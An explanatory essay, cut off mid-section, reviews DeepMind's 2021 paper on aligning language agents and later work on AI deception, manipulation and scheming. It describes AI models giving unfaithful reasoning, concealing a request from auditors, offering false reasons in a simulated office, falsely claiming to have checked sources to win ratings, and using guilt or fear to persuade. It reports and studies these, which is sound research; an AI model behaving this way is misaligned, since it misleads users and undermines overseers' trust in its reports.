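# DeepMind's "Alignment of Language Agents" (2021): what it asked researchers to work on and what became of it

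## What did the paper argue, and why did it put language agents first?

*Alignment of Language Agents* is an AI safety paper released in March 2021 by Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving, six researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London. The previous May, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a large language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text and can then produce fluent prose. ChatGPT, which made a model of that kind available to the general public, came twenty months after the paper. Without running experiments, the six researchers sorted the mistakes a designer can make in building such a system, described four kinds of bad behaviour that could follow, and asked other researchers to work on them.

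"Alignment of Language Agents" defines alignment as getting an AI agent to behave in accordance with what a human wants. An agent here is anything that takes actions, including writing a sentence. The definition leaves open what an agent should do when people disagree about what they want, or when a person's instructions run against that person's interests. Gabriel had written a paper on these questions in 2020.

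*Alignment of Language Agents* takes a narrower aim, intent alignment, from the researcher Paul Christiano. An intent-aligned system is *trying* to do what the human wants, even if it fails. A travel assistant that tries to book the requested flight but picks the wrong airport meets this aim, although its behaviour is wrong. The aim is attractive because such a system may make mistakes but doesn't work against anyone. However, nobody has defined mathematically what it means for a machine to try. A recruiting notice from the laboratory, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, describes a failure of intent alignment as a system that "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". That is easier to picture, but it raises the question of what it means for a machine to know something.

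Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Mikulik, had raised a further worry in 2019. Training selects a model because it scores well on the training examples. The model may do so by pursuing a different objective that coincides with the intended one on those examples but can lead to different behavior in a new situation. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a clear example from experiments in 2022, after the DeepMind paper. Researchers trained agents to fetch cheese from the upper right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to that corner. This tendency partly persisted even when the researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training.

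### Agents that speak and agents that act

Most alignment research before 2021 was about delegate agents, systems that act in the world on a person's behalf, and the usual example was a robot. Kenton and colleagues focus on what they call language agents, machine-learning systems whose only actions are natural-language text. Examples include GPT-3 and programs that play text-based adventure games.

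*Alignment of Language Agents* suggested that researchers had neglected language agents because they thought them fairly harmless, and pointed to a passage in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). That earlier paper set out five research problems and illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or cover up a mess so that its camera no longer registers it. It gave the growing autonomy of AI systems as a reason such accidents would matter more in future. Systems that only make recommendations to people, "such as speech systems", have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", it said, whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage that people have no chance to correct or oversee.

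The remark was made in passing and hedged, and it was reasonable in 2016, when speech systems mostly transcribed dictation or gave canned answers about the weather. But it assumes that a person reviews the output before it has consequences and can catch errors. Kenton and colleagues challenge that assumption because text affects the judgement of the person reviewing it, who may believe something false, follow dangerous advice or give in to pressure. Whether speech is safer than action then depends on how well people can evaluate what they read, which is an empirical question and probably varies a great deal with the subject and the reader.

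The nearest precedent for treating an AI's talk as a possible danger was a 2012 article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, *Thinking inside the box*. They reviewed methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Their Oracle was hypothetical and at least as intelligent as a human. Kenton and colleagues apply the question to systems that already existed and to failures with ordinary causes. They also keep one fear from the older discussion, that a system confined to text might talk its human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom, such as open access to the internet or control of physical equipment.

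### Why language first

Two of the paper's reasons concern urgency. Language models were improving quickly, and a company can release software much faster than it can build, certify and ship a physical product, so the problems of language agents were likely to reach the public sooner than those of household robots. The other two concern tractability. A system that can only produce text has a restricted set of actions, which should make it easier to control, and a system that works in natural language might be able to explain itself to people.

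The tractability reasons fit a little awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If text-only agents are easier to control because they can do less, then the view the paper disputes is partly right. Restricting agents to text also limits only the kind of action they can take, and leaves them a huge number of possible outputs. GPT-3 builds its replies from about 50,000 word fragments, so a reply of a hundred fragments can take roughly $10^{470}$ forms, and nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance. The sensible reading is that text-only agents are somewhat safer because they can't directly do certain things, such as move money or open a valve, but that this doesn't reduce the risk from persuasion.

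The hope for plain-language explanations has a similar weakness, because an agent can also use language to mislead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues planted a hint in the prompt about which answer the user favoured. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced step-by-step reasoning that ended at the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and did not see the effect, but one informal attempt on one model is weak evidence. The original result still shows that a readable explanation can leave out what produced the answer.

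Kenton and colleagues deliberately consider only accidents, in which the designer meant well but got something wrong. They leave out job loss and malicious use, in which a person sets out to do harm with the system. Their discussion of deception also excludes people who fool AI systems and people who use AI to fool each other. The boundary between accidents and misuse isn't entirely clear, because they count instructions for making weapons among harmful outputs, and somebody usually has to ask for those.

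### Three ways to get the specification wrong

Kenton and colleagues attribute the bad behaviours to misspecification, the gap between what a designer intended and what the designer implemented. They identify three places where it occurs and say there may be others.

The data comes first, which here includes rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Winning and losing at chess are simple to define, but hardly anything people want from a conversation is. Designers therefore use a proxy they can measure, which may contain a bug or omit something they didn't think of. The system's observations can also be wrong. For example, what a chatbot learns from simulated people may not work with real people, whose quirks are different.

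Language models such as GPT-3 instead learn by predicting the hidden last word in a stretch of web text, so whatever people wrote becomes the standard of correctness, including their prejudices and factual errors. OpenAI tried to clean GPT-3's web text with an automatic filter that scored each document by its resemblance to WebText, a smaller collection of better quality. But other researchers had already found evidence of bias in WebText, so the filter's standard was itself somewhat flawed. Kenton and colleagues also expected models to start learning from text that earlier models had written.

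The training process can go wrong even when the data is fine. Their example is the choice between two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, for an agent that people sometimes interrupt. Both algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and after every step they nudge it towards a target. Write $r$ for the reward just received, $\gamma$ for the discount on later rewards and $s'$ for the next situation. The targets are:

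$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r+\gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad r+\gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action that actually comes next, while the maximum in Q-learning runs over every action $b$ that the agent could take. The difference matters when somebody overrides the agent. Suppose a robot can use a corridor, worth 10 if it carries on to the end, or a longer route worth 7 (these numbers are invented and ignore the discount). Half the time a supervisor turns it back in the corridor, and being turned back is worth 0. SARSA averages over what really happened and values the corridor at 5, so the robot learns to take the longer route, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning counts only the best available next action, so it still values the corridor at 10 and the robot keeps using it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had shown in 2016 that Q-learning converges on behaviour that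 ignores interruptions and that SARSA does not. A designer who wanted the robot to ignore interruptions but chose SARSA could not discover the mistake by inspecting the rewards.

The other example of a faulty training process is closer to language. Suppose a system is rewarded for accurate forecasts, and people read the forecasts and act on them. A prediction that a bank will fail can start the run that makes it fail. Because forecasts can change what happens, training can favour answers that make themselves true or make later questions easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues point to earlier work on changing the training process to remove this incentive. Armstrong and a co-author, for example, proposed scoring the system only when nobody gets to read its answer.

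The third place is distributional shift, when a system meets situations unlike those in its training. Designers may not have considered these situations, and those who have must still specify which ones matter and what should stay constant across them. Models that do equally well on the training data and on held-out data of the same type can behave quite differently elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues give a language example from 2020, when Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. He asked which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, a play on Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence without meaning, and GPT-3 replied that such ideas "are the ideas of a sleep furiously". Arram Sabeti then showed that a prompt with a few examples of how to respond to nonsense fixed this answer and some others, but GPT-3 still answered many nonsense questions with nonsense.

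The nonsense case fits its category only loosely. Web pages seldom contain a silly question followed by someone pointing out that it is silly, so the failure could be classed as a data problem. Sabeti's partial success also suggests that GPT-3 could often recognize nonsense but had not been trained to say so. The bank forecast could equally count as a badly chosen reward. Because a failure will often belong under two of the three headings, they are more useful as a checklist of places for a designer to look than as a way to diagnose a given failure.

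### The four requests

For each kind of bad behaviour, Kenton and colleagues end with a call for research:

- **Deception:** more work on detecting it in text that AI systems generate.
- **Manipulation:** ways to measure and reduce the manipulation of people by language agents.
- **Harmful content:** ways to measure and reduce it, building on existing studies of bias and toxicity in language models.
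- **Objective gaming:** more examples, both from real use and from controlled settings, and methods for avoiding it.

"Alignment of Language Agents" doesn't rank its four requests or set milestones for judging whether they have been met. The conclusion does seem to emphasize some problems over others. It calls deception, manipulation and harmful content "of particular concern", then says gaming is only just beginning to appear in language agents and leaves it out of the final appeal. The paper also expresses a general wish that designers give agents some awareness that their specification is probably wrong in places, so that they act with this in mind.

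### How the case for priority aged

The DeepMind group was right about the timing. Language models reached the public as general-purpose products well before general-purpose robots did, and brought the problems of conversation with them. Amanda Askell and colleagues made a similar case in December 2021 in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which has no authors in common with the DeepMind paper. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *AI alignment*, they wrote that researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, since no capable general-purpose AI was available to study, and that large language models had removed it.

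The text-only restriction fared worse. Kenton and colleagues had called the line between language agents and delegate agents fuzzy, because someone could always connect a language agent to physical equipment. OpenAI did the equivalent within the year. In December 2021 it described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by operating a web browser through text commands. Software can turn a model's text into action by carrying out the commands in it, without any change to the model. Developers added such tools because they make models more useful, and no model had to persuade them. By April 2024 *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), an essay first published in the magazine *Aeon*, was predicting that models like GPT-4 would matter most as the "executive centre" of systems with tools for learning about the world and acting on it. By 2026 the leading models routinely run code, search the web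 and operate other programs in commercial use.

That defeats the argument based on easy control, at least for the systems people now worry about most. It weakens the four requests much less, because a model that can delete files can still mislead the person who asks what it deleted, and a false report matters more when the model has acted.

The meaning of "language agent" changed along with the technology. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, define language agents as systems that use large language models to interact with the world. Their opening diagram shows three uses of a model. In the simplest, the model takes in text and produces text. In a language agent, software turns observations of the environment into text, the model picks an action, and the result comes back as a new observation. In the most complex, the model also manages its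 own memory and reasoning. GPT-3, as DeepMind's researchers discussed it, fits the simplest use, which this scheme doesn't count as an agent. Sumers and colleagues cite four works from 2023 for the term, but not the DeepMind paper.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use "language agent" in the new sense. They mean a language model plus files that hold the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary English, and a program that feeds these back to the model so that it can decide what to do next. A commenter under their post pointed out that an earlier paper, presumably DeepMind's, had already used the term for something else. They replied "good catch" and promised to think about it, but kept the term in the journal version.

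The two groups also disagree about misspecification. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents in their sense largely escape it, because the designer can state the goal in English instead of encoding it in a reward. They take another researcher's estimate of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if someone builds human-level general AI, and suggest that language agents could lower it to 1.9% on modest assumptions or 0.05% on bolder ones. The DeepMind analysis gives a reason to doubt this, because the model that interprets the English instruction was itself trained on flawed web text and with imperfect rewards. The misspecification may therefore have moved from the stated goal to the model's training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this worry and play it down, partly on the ground that the model inside such an agent gets no information that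 its outputs control anything, but developers now routinely describe the available tools in the prompt.

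## How does the paper define deception and manipulation, and do the definitions work?

Kenton and colleagues took their definition of deception from biology. Researchers who study animal signals can't ask a bird what it meant. People who study language models can ask, but they don't know whether to trust the answer. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, in a 2005 book on animal communication, had handled the problem by looking only at what a signal does. In the version for AI, which adds one phrase to theirs, a signal is deceptive if:

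1. a person registers something, Y, from the AI, and Y may be the AI's silence;
2. the person responds in a way that (a) benefits the AI and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X;
3. X is false in this case.

Suppose a bird gives the alarm call for a hawk when there is no hawk. The other birds flee, and the caller eats the food they leave behind. The call is Y and the presence of a hawk is X. Fleeing would make sense if there were a hawk, and it benefits the caller, but there is no hawk.

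"Alignment of Language Agents" adds the phrase about silence to Searcy and Nowicki's definition. They had left silence out because the idea of deceptive silence applies mostly to animals that cooperate, and nobody expects cooperation from rivals in a fight. People do expect it from an AI that is supposed to help them. Every reply leaves out nearly everything that could be said, but clause 2(b) keeps the definition from counting every omission as deception, because the silence has to mean something to the person who notices it.

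Nothing in the list concerns what the AI believes or intends. Biologists call this functional deception, as opposed to intentional deception, in which the signaller means to cause a false belief. Kenton and colleagues chose the functional definition because it is hard to say whether existing AI systems have intentions, and may remain hard for future ones.

The benefit clause partly replaces a requirement of intent. A false statement that brings the AI no benefit counts as an error. The distinction is practical because errors have many causes, including chance, and may never go away entirely, while designers choose what benefits an AI and can change it. Kenton and colleagues offer two ways to measure benefit. One uses the base objective, meaning the loss or reward that the system is trained on. The other uses an objective that an observer infers from the system's behaviour outside its training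 conditions.

White lies count as deception because the definition doesn't consider whether the person deceived gains or loses. "Alignment of Language Agents" justifies this on the grounds that people should know whether an AI's statements are true, and that an AI can usually help them without deceiving them. But the definition still requires that the AI benefit. An assistant that praises a bad poem therefore deceives the poet only if the praise earns the assistant a better rating. Otherwise, the praise is merely an error.

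### Manipulation

Much manipulation involves no falsehood. The examples in *Alignment of Language Agents* include flattering a person, making them feel guilty, leading them to doubt their own judgement, and threatening to stop talking to them. Philosophers have no agreed theory of what these have in common, so the definition joins three accounts with "or". A language agent's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and the response has at least one of these causes:

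- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, because the agent would impose a cost for refusing.

The clause on deliberation reflects an account that goes back to the philosopher Joseph Raz, on which manipulation bypasses reason. Nobody has settled what bypassing reason means, and the account seems to make graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body manipulative, even though they frighten people with the truth. Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trickery that puts a fault into someone's beliefs, desires or emotions. His definition covers making people doubt themselves but not charm, peer pressure or emotional blackmail. An account based on pressure covers emotional blackmail but leaves out much of the trickery.

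Combining the accounts covers cases that either one misses, but it also keeps any case that one of them wrongly includes, such as the smoking pictures. Kenton and colleagues accept this for safety reasons, because they would rather know about all such influence, including the beneficial kind. They take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. They acknowledge as a notable downside that a moving story or a joke with a misleading set-up could also qualify.

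The definition counts a communication as manipulative only if the human's response benefits the agent, which narrows it more than the paper's discussion suggests. A frightening but true health warning could count if it came from an app rewarded for each user who quits smoking, but not if it came from a system with nothing to gain.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant a question about tax. The assistant answers and adds that it checked the official guidance, which it never opened. The user would have rated the answer alone 3 out of 5, but gives it 5 because of the claim. In one version of the example, the assistant's reward is the user's rating. In the other, the reward depends only on whether the tax answer is correct.

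| Clause | Rating is the reward | Rating doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| The user registers Y | The claim to have checked | The same |
| The response is appropriate if Y means X | A checked answer deserves a higher rating | The same |
| X is false | The assistant never opened the guidance | The same |
| The response benefits the assistant | Yes, its reward rises from 3 to 5 | No, its reward stays the same |
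| Verdict | Deception | Error |

The user is equally misled whether the assistant deceives or makes an error. The distinction is useful mainly to the designer, who can respond to deception by removing the incentive for it, for example by showing raters which pages the assistant opened. Removing the incentive would not fix an error, so the designer would have to look for another cause.

When the rating counts, the claim is also manipulative, because a false belief is a faulty mental state. The two definitions therefore overlap heavily. The case is also a small example of feedback tampering, because the assistant influences the person whose feedback trains it.

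The definition has a gap when the reward stops but the behaviour continues. Suppose the company trains the assistant on ratings, then stops collecting them and releases it. The assistant still claims to have checked things, but it no longer receives any reward. Read literally, the definition now classes these claims as "error", even though the reward produced the habit. In *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) cite the DeepMind paper for the functional approach and fix this problem by counting "actual or potential" benefit. To distinguish deception from a mistake that happens to bring a benefit, they propose testing whether the false signal recurs, becomes more likely as its benefit grows, and changes what the receiver does. In the tax example, a researcher could vary how much ratings matter and count the false claims.

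Their other revision works less well. It requires the receiver's belief to conflict with the signaller's, but allows the receiver's belief to be true. This attributes beliefs to machines again, which the functional approach was meant to avoid.

### Objections from Carroll and colleagues

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss the DeepMind definition by name. They group ideas about manipulation under incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with each.

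They observe that Kenton and colleagues avoid the question of intent, and they see problems with both including intent in the definition and leaving it out. Researchers don't agree on how to measure a machine's intent, so a definition that includes it is hard to apply. But a definition without it covers too much. For example, a system that tries random actions while learning might hit on a manipulative message that happens to earn a reward, which looks like an accident.

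Kenton and colleagues say that the benefit clause is meant to capture *systematic* manipulation, the kind that the objective encourages. The clauses as written apply to one message at a time, but requiring the behaviour to recur would deal with the random case without mentioning intent. Kenton and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a human manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. This helps their case less than it seems to, because, as Carroll and colleagues describe Baron's view, the manipulator must still intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it.

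A more serious objection is that the three causes are hard to assess in practice. People often can't tell how something influenced them, and asking whether an AI changed their mind may prompt them to say yes. To call a change in someone's beliefs harmful, a researcher needs some idea of how that person would have changed anyway, and choosing that baseline involves value judgements. Carroll and colleagues also think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They would call an open threat coercion, so the clause on pressure partly covers something other than manipulation. Kenton and colleagues could answer that they care about noticing such behaviour, whatever its name. That is fair if the definition is a list of things to watch for, but it doesn't help someone who has to label a thousand conversations. Kenton and colleagues had themselves admitted that it isn't clear what counts as bypassing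 deliberation.

The remaining objection concerns incentives. Kenton and colleagues wrote that an observer can use the agent's objective function to assess whether a person's response benefited the agent. Carroll and colleagues answer that the objective often isn't enough, because a model may copy manipulative passages from its training data, and then the problem lies in the data. "Alignment of Language Agents" covers this case by treating flawed data as a kind of misspecification, to be fixed with better data. That reply is consistent, but few users would accept its implication that a chatbot isn't manipulating them if it makes them feel guilty by copying how characters in novels talk.

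### What can benefit a system that only predicts text?

The difficulty goes deeper for a model like GPT-3, whose whole training consists of predicting text. Its loss on a training passage with words $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is

$$L=-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Somebody had already written the passage. Nothing in the formula depends on how a later reader responds to what the model writes, so no response can lower the loss, and clause 2(a) fails every time. Measured by its base objective, GPT-3 could not deceive or manipulate anybody, however false or cruel its output. That is an awkward result for a paper that uses GPT-3 as a leading example of a language agent.

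One small exception is that readers might repost the model's output, which would make the web text used to train later models easier to predict. But ordinary training on a fixed collection of text never rewards the current model for this, so the benefit would be a coincidence.

The definition works better in some cases if the model's objective is inferred from its behaviour. If the model is given the opening of a swindler's e-mail, it may continue with a persuasive request for bank details. "Get the bank details" is an objective that predicts this text well, and a victim who complies helps achieve it, so the definition counts the e-mail as deception, as most people would want. In a passage on incentives, Kenton and colleagues defend this kind of inference using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that it is legitimate to treat a system as pursuing an objective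 if that predicts its behaviour well, whatever is going on inside. However, if the prompt is the opening of a bank's fraud warning, the same model will write as though it wanted to protect the victim. An objective inferred from one conversation is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who work at Google DeepMind but did not write the 2021 paper, explain why such inferences are shaky in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because they can be fairly sure it wants food or safety. With a language model, they are unsure of both what it wants and what it believes. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model wants lower training loss to saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes, which may be true in an abstract sense but isn't something the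 animal thinks about.

Their comparison counts against defining benefit by the system's inferred objective, because that objective has to describe what the system is trying to do, which is close to the intent the definition was supposed to avoid. It isn't a problem when benefit means reward, since biologists measure benefit to an animal in the same abstract way.

The problem is less serious for current chatbots because developers usually train them on human judgements after the text-prediction stage, and in that training a person's response affects the reward. Carroll and colleagues think this probably gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means available, including manipulation. "Benefit" then has a definite meaning for that part of the training, but not for behaviour the model learned earlier.

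### Two rival definitions

*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) also doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or intentions. It defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and cites Carroll and colleagues, among others, for similar definitions. The word "systematically" excludes one-off accidents. The AI need not benefit from anyone's response.

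The two definitions differ on text prediction. Park and colleagues count imitating text as an outcome other than the truth. They would therefore class a model as deceptive if it repeats the popular belief that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, whereas the DeepMind definition treats this as an error. Park and colleagues' definition covers more of the falsehoods that reach the public, but it is less informative about the cause because it groups a model that repeats a common mistake with a poker program that bluffs.

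*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), by contrast, requires intent. It doesn't cite the DeepMind paper, but its definition comes from work that Ward did with Tom Everitt, one of that paper's six authors. Under this definition, one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

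They use behavioural tests for belief and intent, which they illustrate with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked. It also gets 1 point for standing firm if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. In equilibrium, the defender always stands firm, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 points by bluffing, but would get only 1 by retreating honestly, because it would then be attacked.

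The attacker believes that a weak defender is strong, in the sense that the attacker acts as it would if it had seen strength, and would act differently if it had seen weakness. The test for intent supposes that the attacker will stay away whatever the defender does. A weak defender would then do better to retreat, for 3 points. It bluffs only because the bluff keeps the attacker away, so it intends that result. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this notion of intent as behavioural and not mentalistic, which seems right. This weakens the original case for leaving intent out, because an observer can test for this kind of intent without knowing anything about a machine's inner life.

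Kenton and colleagues would also call the bluff deception. The definitions give different answers for a robot built to always stand firm, whether it is strong or weak. If it is weak, its stance misleads attackers and keeps them away, which benefits the robot, so it meets every functional clause. But it would stand firm even if no attack were possible, so it does not intend to mislead anyone.

The same test is much harder to run on the tax assistant. A researcher would have to guarantee it a 5 whatever it said and see whether it stopped claiming to have checked. The result might depend on whether the assistant only reads about the guarantee or is retrained under it. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible situation in their games, but they warn that this may be impossible in larger games.

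### The argument about intent since 2025

By 2025 researchers were reporting that language models schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued goals their developers didn't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers unconsciously prompted the apes' signs and then read sentences into them. *Lessons from a Chimp* doesn't cite the DeepMind paper, but it thanks Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, for comments.

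Summerfield and colleagues hold that a deceiver must both mislead somebody with false information and privately keep an accurate picture of the facts. Where an experiment can't establish the second condition, they say, researchers should be careful with words such as "pretend". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. Defenders of intentional language can accept the comparison and still object that users deal with the character, so it is useful to talk about the character's aims if doing so predicts what it will do next.

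Summerfield and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which a model playing a company's assistant followed a request to write favourable comments about the company's electric vehicle research. When told of an audit and asked to report any unethical requests, it didn't mention this one. The experimenters called that spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have regarded the request as unethical. Under the functional definition, what the model thought is irrelevant, and silence can be deceptive. But the definition still doesn't support the experimenters' claim, because no reward to the model depended on the auditors' reaction. Judged by the base objective, its silence was at most an error.

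Smith and colleagues object that the functional definition is too broad. They think the case for worrying about deception is "intrinsically intentional", because the feared system knows that it is being tested, wants a particular outcome and decides to mislead its testers. Developers can measure flattery and train it away, whereas such a system might work to defeat the measurement. The functional definition doesn't distinguish flattery from this kind of deception. It also groups a stick insect, whose body fools predators without the insect doing anything, with a poker player who bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks.

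They also argue that the best evidence of intent to deceive is an action that contradicts what someone said. Language agents in the 2021 sense only produce text, so they can't provide this evidence. In the tax example, a log of the pages the assistant opened would show whether it had checked, but only a tool-using agent has such a log.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a proposal that comes close to repairing the benefit clause. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies it. The denial may protect the system's gains, but that isn't why the system made it. Clause 2(a) requires only that the response benefit the AI, so it doesn't distinguish this system from one that denies the trade in order to protect its gains.

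Shkolnikov suggests comparing two falsehoods: denying a trade that happened, which protects the gains, and confessing to one that didn't, which gains nothing. If a model favours the falsehood only when it brings an advantage, that advantage probably contributed to the choice. In experiments on two families of models, some behaviour that looked deceptive had no such mechanism behind it, but in other cases the recipient's knowledge did affect the model's preference for misleading. He argues that even then, the aim may have come from the prompt or the training data rather than the model.

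In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) keep to a behavioural definition rather than the intent-based one from Ward and Everitt's work, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. In their simulated office, AI agents divided up work for employees, two of whom had privately said they wouldn't work with a certain colleague. Of the 135 agents built on openly available models that acted on this wish, 107 gave false reasons for doing so or cited a true consideration that wasn't their real reason. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim wasn't false. It is hard to tell whether such an agent privately keeps an accurate picture of the facts, as Summerfield and colleagues require.

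The functional definition also fits these agents poorly. They had no explicit payoff, and the employee each agent represented, rather than the agent itself, stood to gain from the false reasons. The agents would count as deceptive only if clause 2(a) covered benefits to whoever the AI is acting for.

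## What became of its call to detect and reduce deception and manipulation?

The DeepMind researchers had little earlier work on deception or manipulation by AI to build on in March 2021. Others had written programs to detect lies in human writing, but Kenton and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried this on general text written by an AI. The closest work was on question answering, where an answer can be compared with the correct one. They also pointed to a 2017 experiment in which a program that practised negotiating against itself learned to deceive, although nobody had designed it to. Attempts to measure or reduce manipulation by AI systems were at an early stage, and none dealt with language agents.

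Researchers have since built lie detectors that examine a model's answers or its internal activity. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues review possible safeguards in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) and warn that these detectors have serious limitations. The critiques they cite include a 2023 paper whose authors include Kenton and Mikulik. Smith and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which follows from their doubts about reading a model's beliefs. Testing a detector requires examples that are known to be deceptive, and those are hard to get.

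### Measuring manipulation

The request for ways to measure manipulation led to more work, much of it from DeepMind. Kenton and Everitt co-wrote both the 2021 paper and El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 review, which cites the earlier paper when discussing peer pressure and threats. The review defines an AI's output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting their mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. This definition makes deception a kind of manipulation.

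The definition no longer requires that the AI benefit, so it can cover a model trained only to predict text. But without that requirement, the definition no longer points designers to a faulty incentive.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished harm from the process of manipulation from harm caused by its outcome. Outcomes vary from person to person, and persuading someone to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. The process is easier to study before release, since much of it is visible in the text. They listed techniques to look for, such as stirring up fear or making people doubt their own perception. They also planned tests on people, including one in which a model would try to persuade participants to download a harmless fake virus.

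Two years later, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reported nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Weidinger, another of the six 2021 authors, is a senior author. The paper doesn't cite *Alignment of Language Agents*, so the two are linked through the 2024 review and their shared authors.

Participants first rated their opinion, from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment, or a choice between two food supplements. Most then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side. In one condition it had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other it had only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group turned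 over cards whose arguments also favoured one side.

Everyone then rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of about three dollars. Participants learned at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

| Topic | Chatting compared with reading cards | Told to manipulate compared with given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
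| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their opinion, or agreed to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Investment | More people strengthened or reversed their opinion, or staked their bonus | More people strengthened their opinion, with no significant difference in reversals or stakes |
| Supplements | Mixed: with only the goal, the model strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did | More people reversed their opinion |

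Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model check every response in the public policy chats for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the chat model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the chat model had only the goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common. Four of the eight techniques resemble examples in the 2021 paper: guilt, fear, social pressure and making people doubt themselves.

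The model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often in one condition, but it was no more successful there at changing minds about policy. Ordinary argument may have caused most of the changes of opinion, since the study's measures of success count every change, whatever its cause. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that attacked other groups were more likely to. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

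The 8.8% figure is the most relevant to the 2021 paper because nobody told the model to use those techniques. But the model's instructions were to win people over without revealing that aim, and the paper's concern was manipulation that no designer intended. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often an assistant manipulates people when it has no hidden goal.

Even so, manipulation became something a developer tests for before releasing a model. Google published earlier results from this method in the 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which summarizes the model's abilities and risks, and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The 2026 paper added counts of manipulative techniques and a breakdown by topic and country. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a reassuring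 result in one country is weak evidence of what the test would find in another.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

*Alignment of Language Agents* singled out feedback tampering, such as the tax assistant's false claim to have checked, as a worry. Everitt and others had proposed three ways to remove the incentive to tamper, but these were hard to implement or made it harder for users to correct a faulty reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested having someone other than the user judge the system's behaviour as another safeguard.

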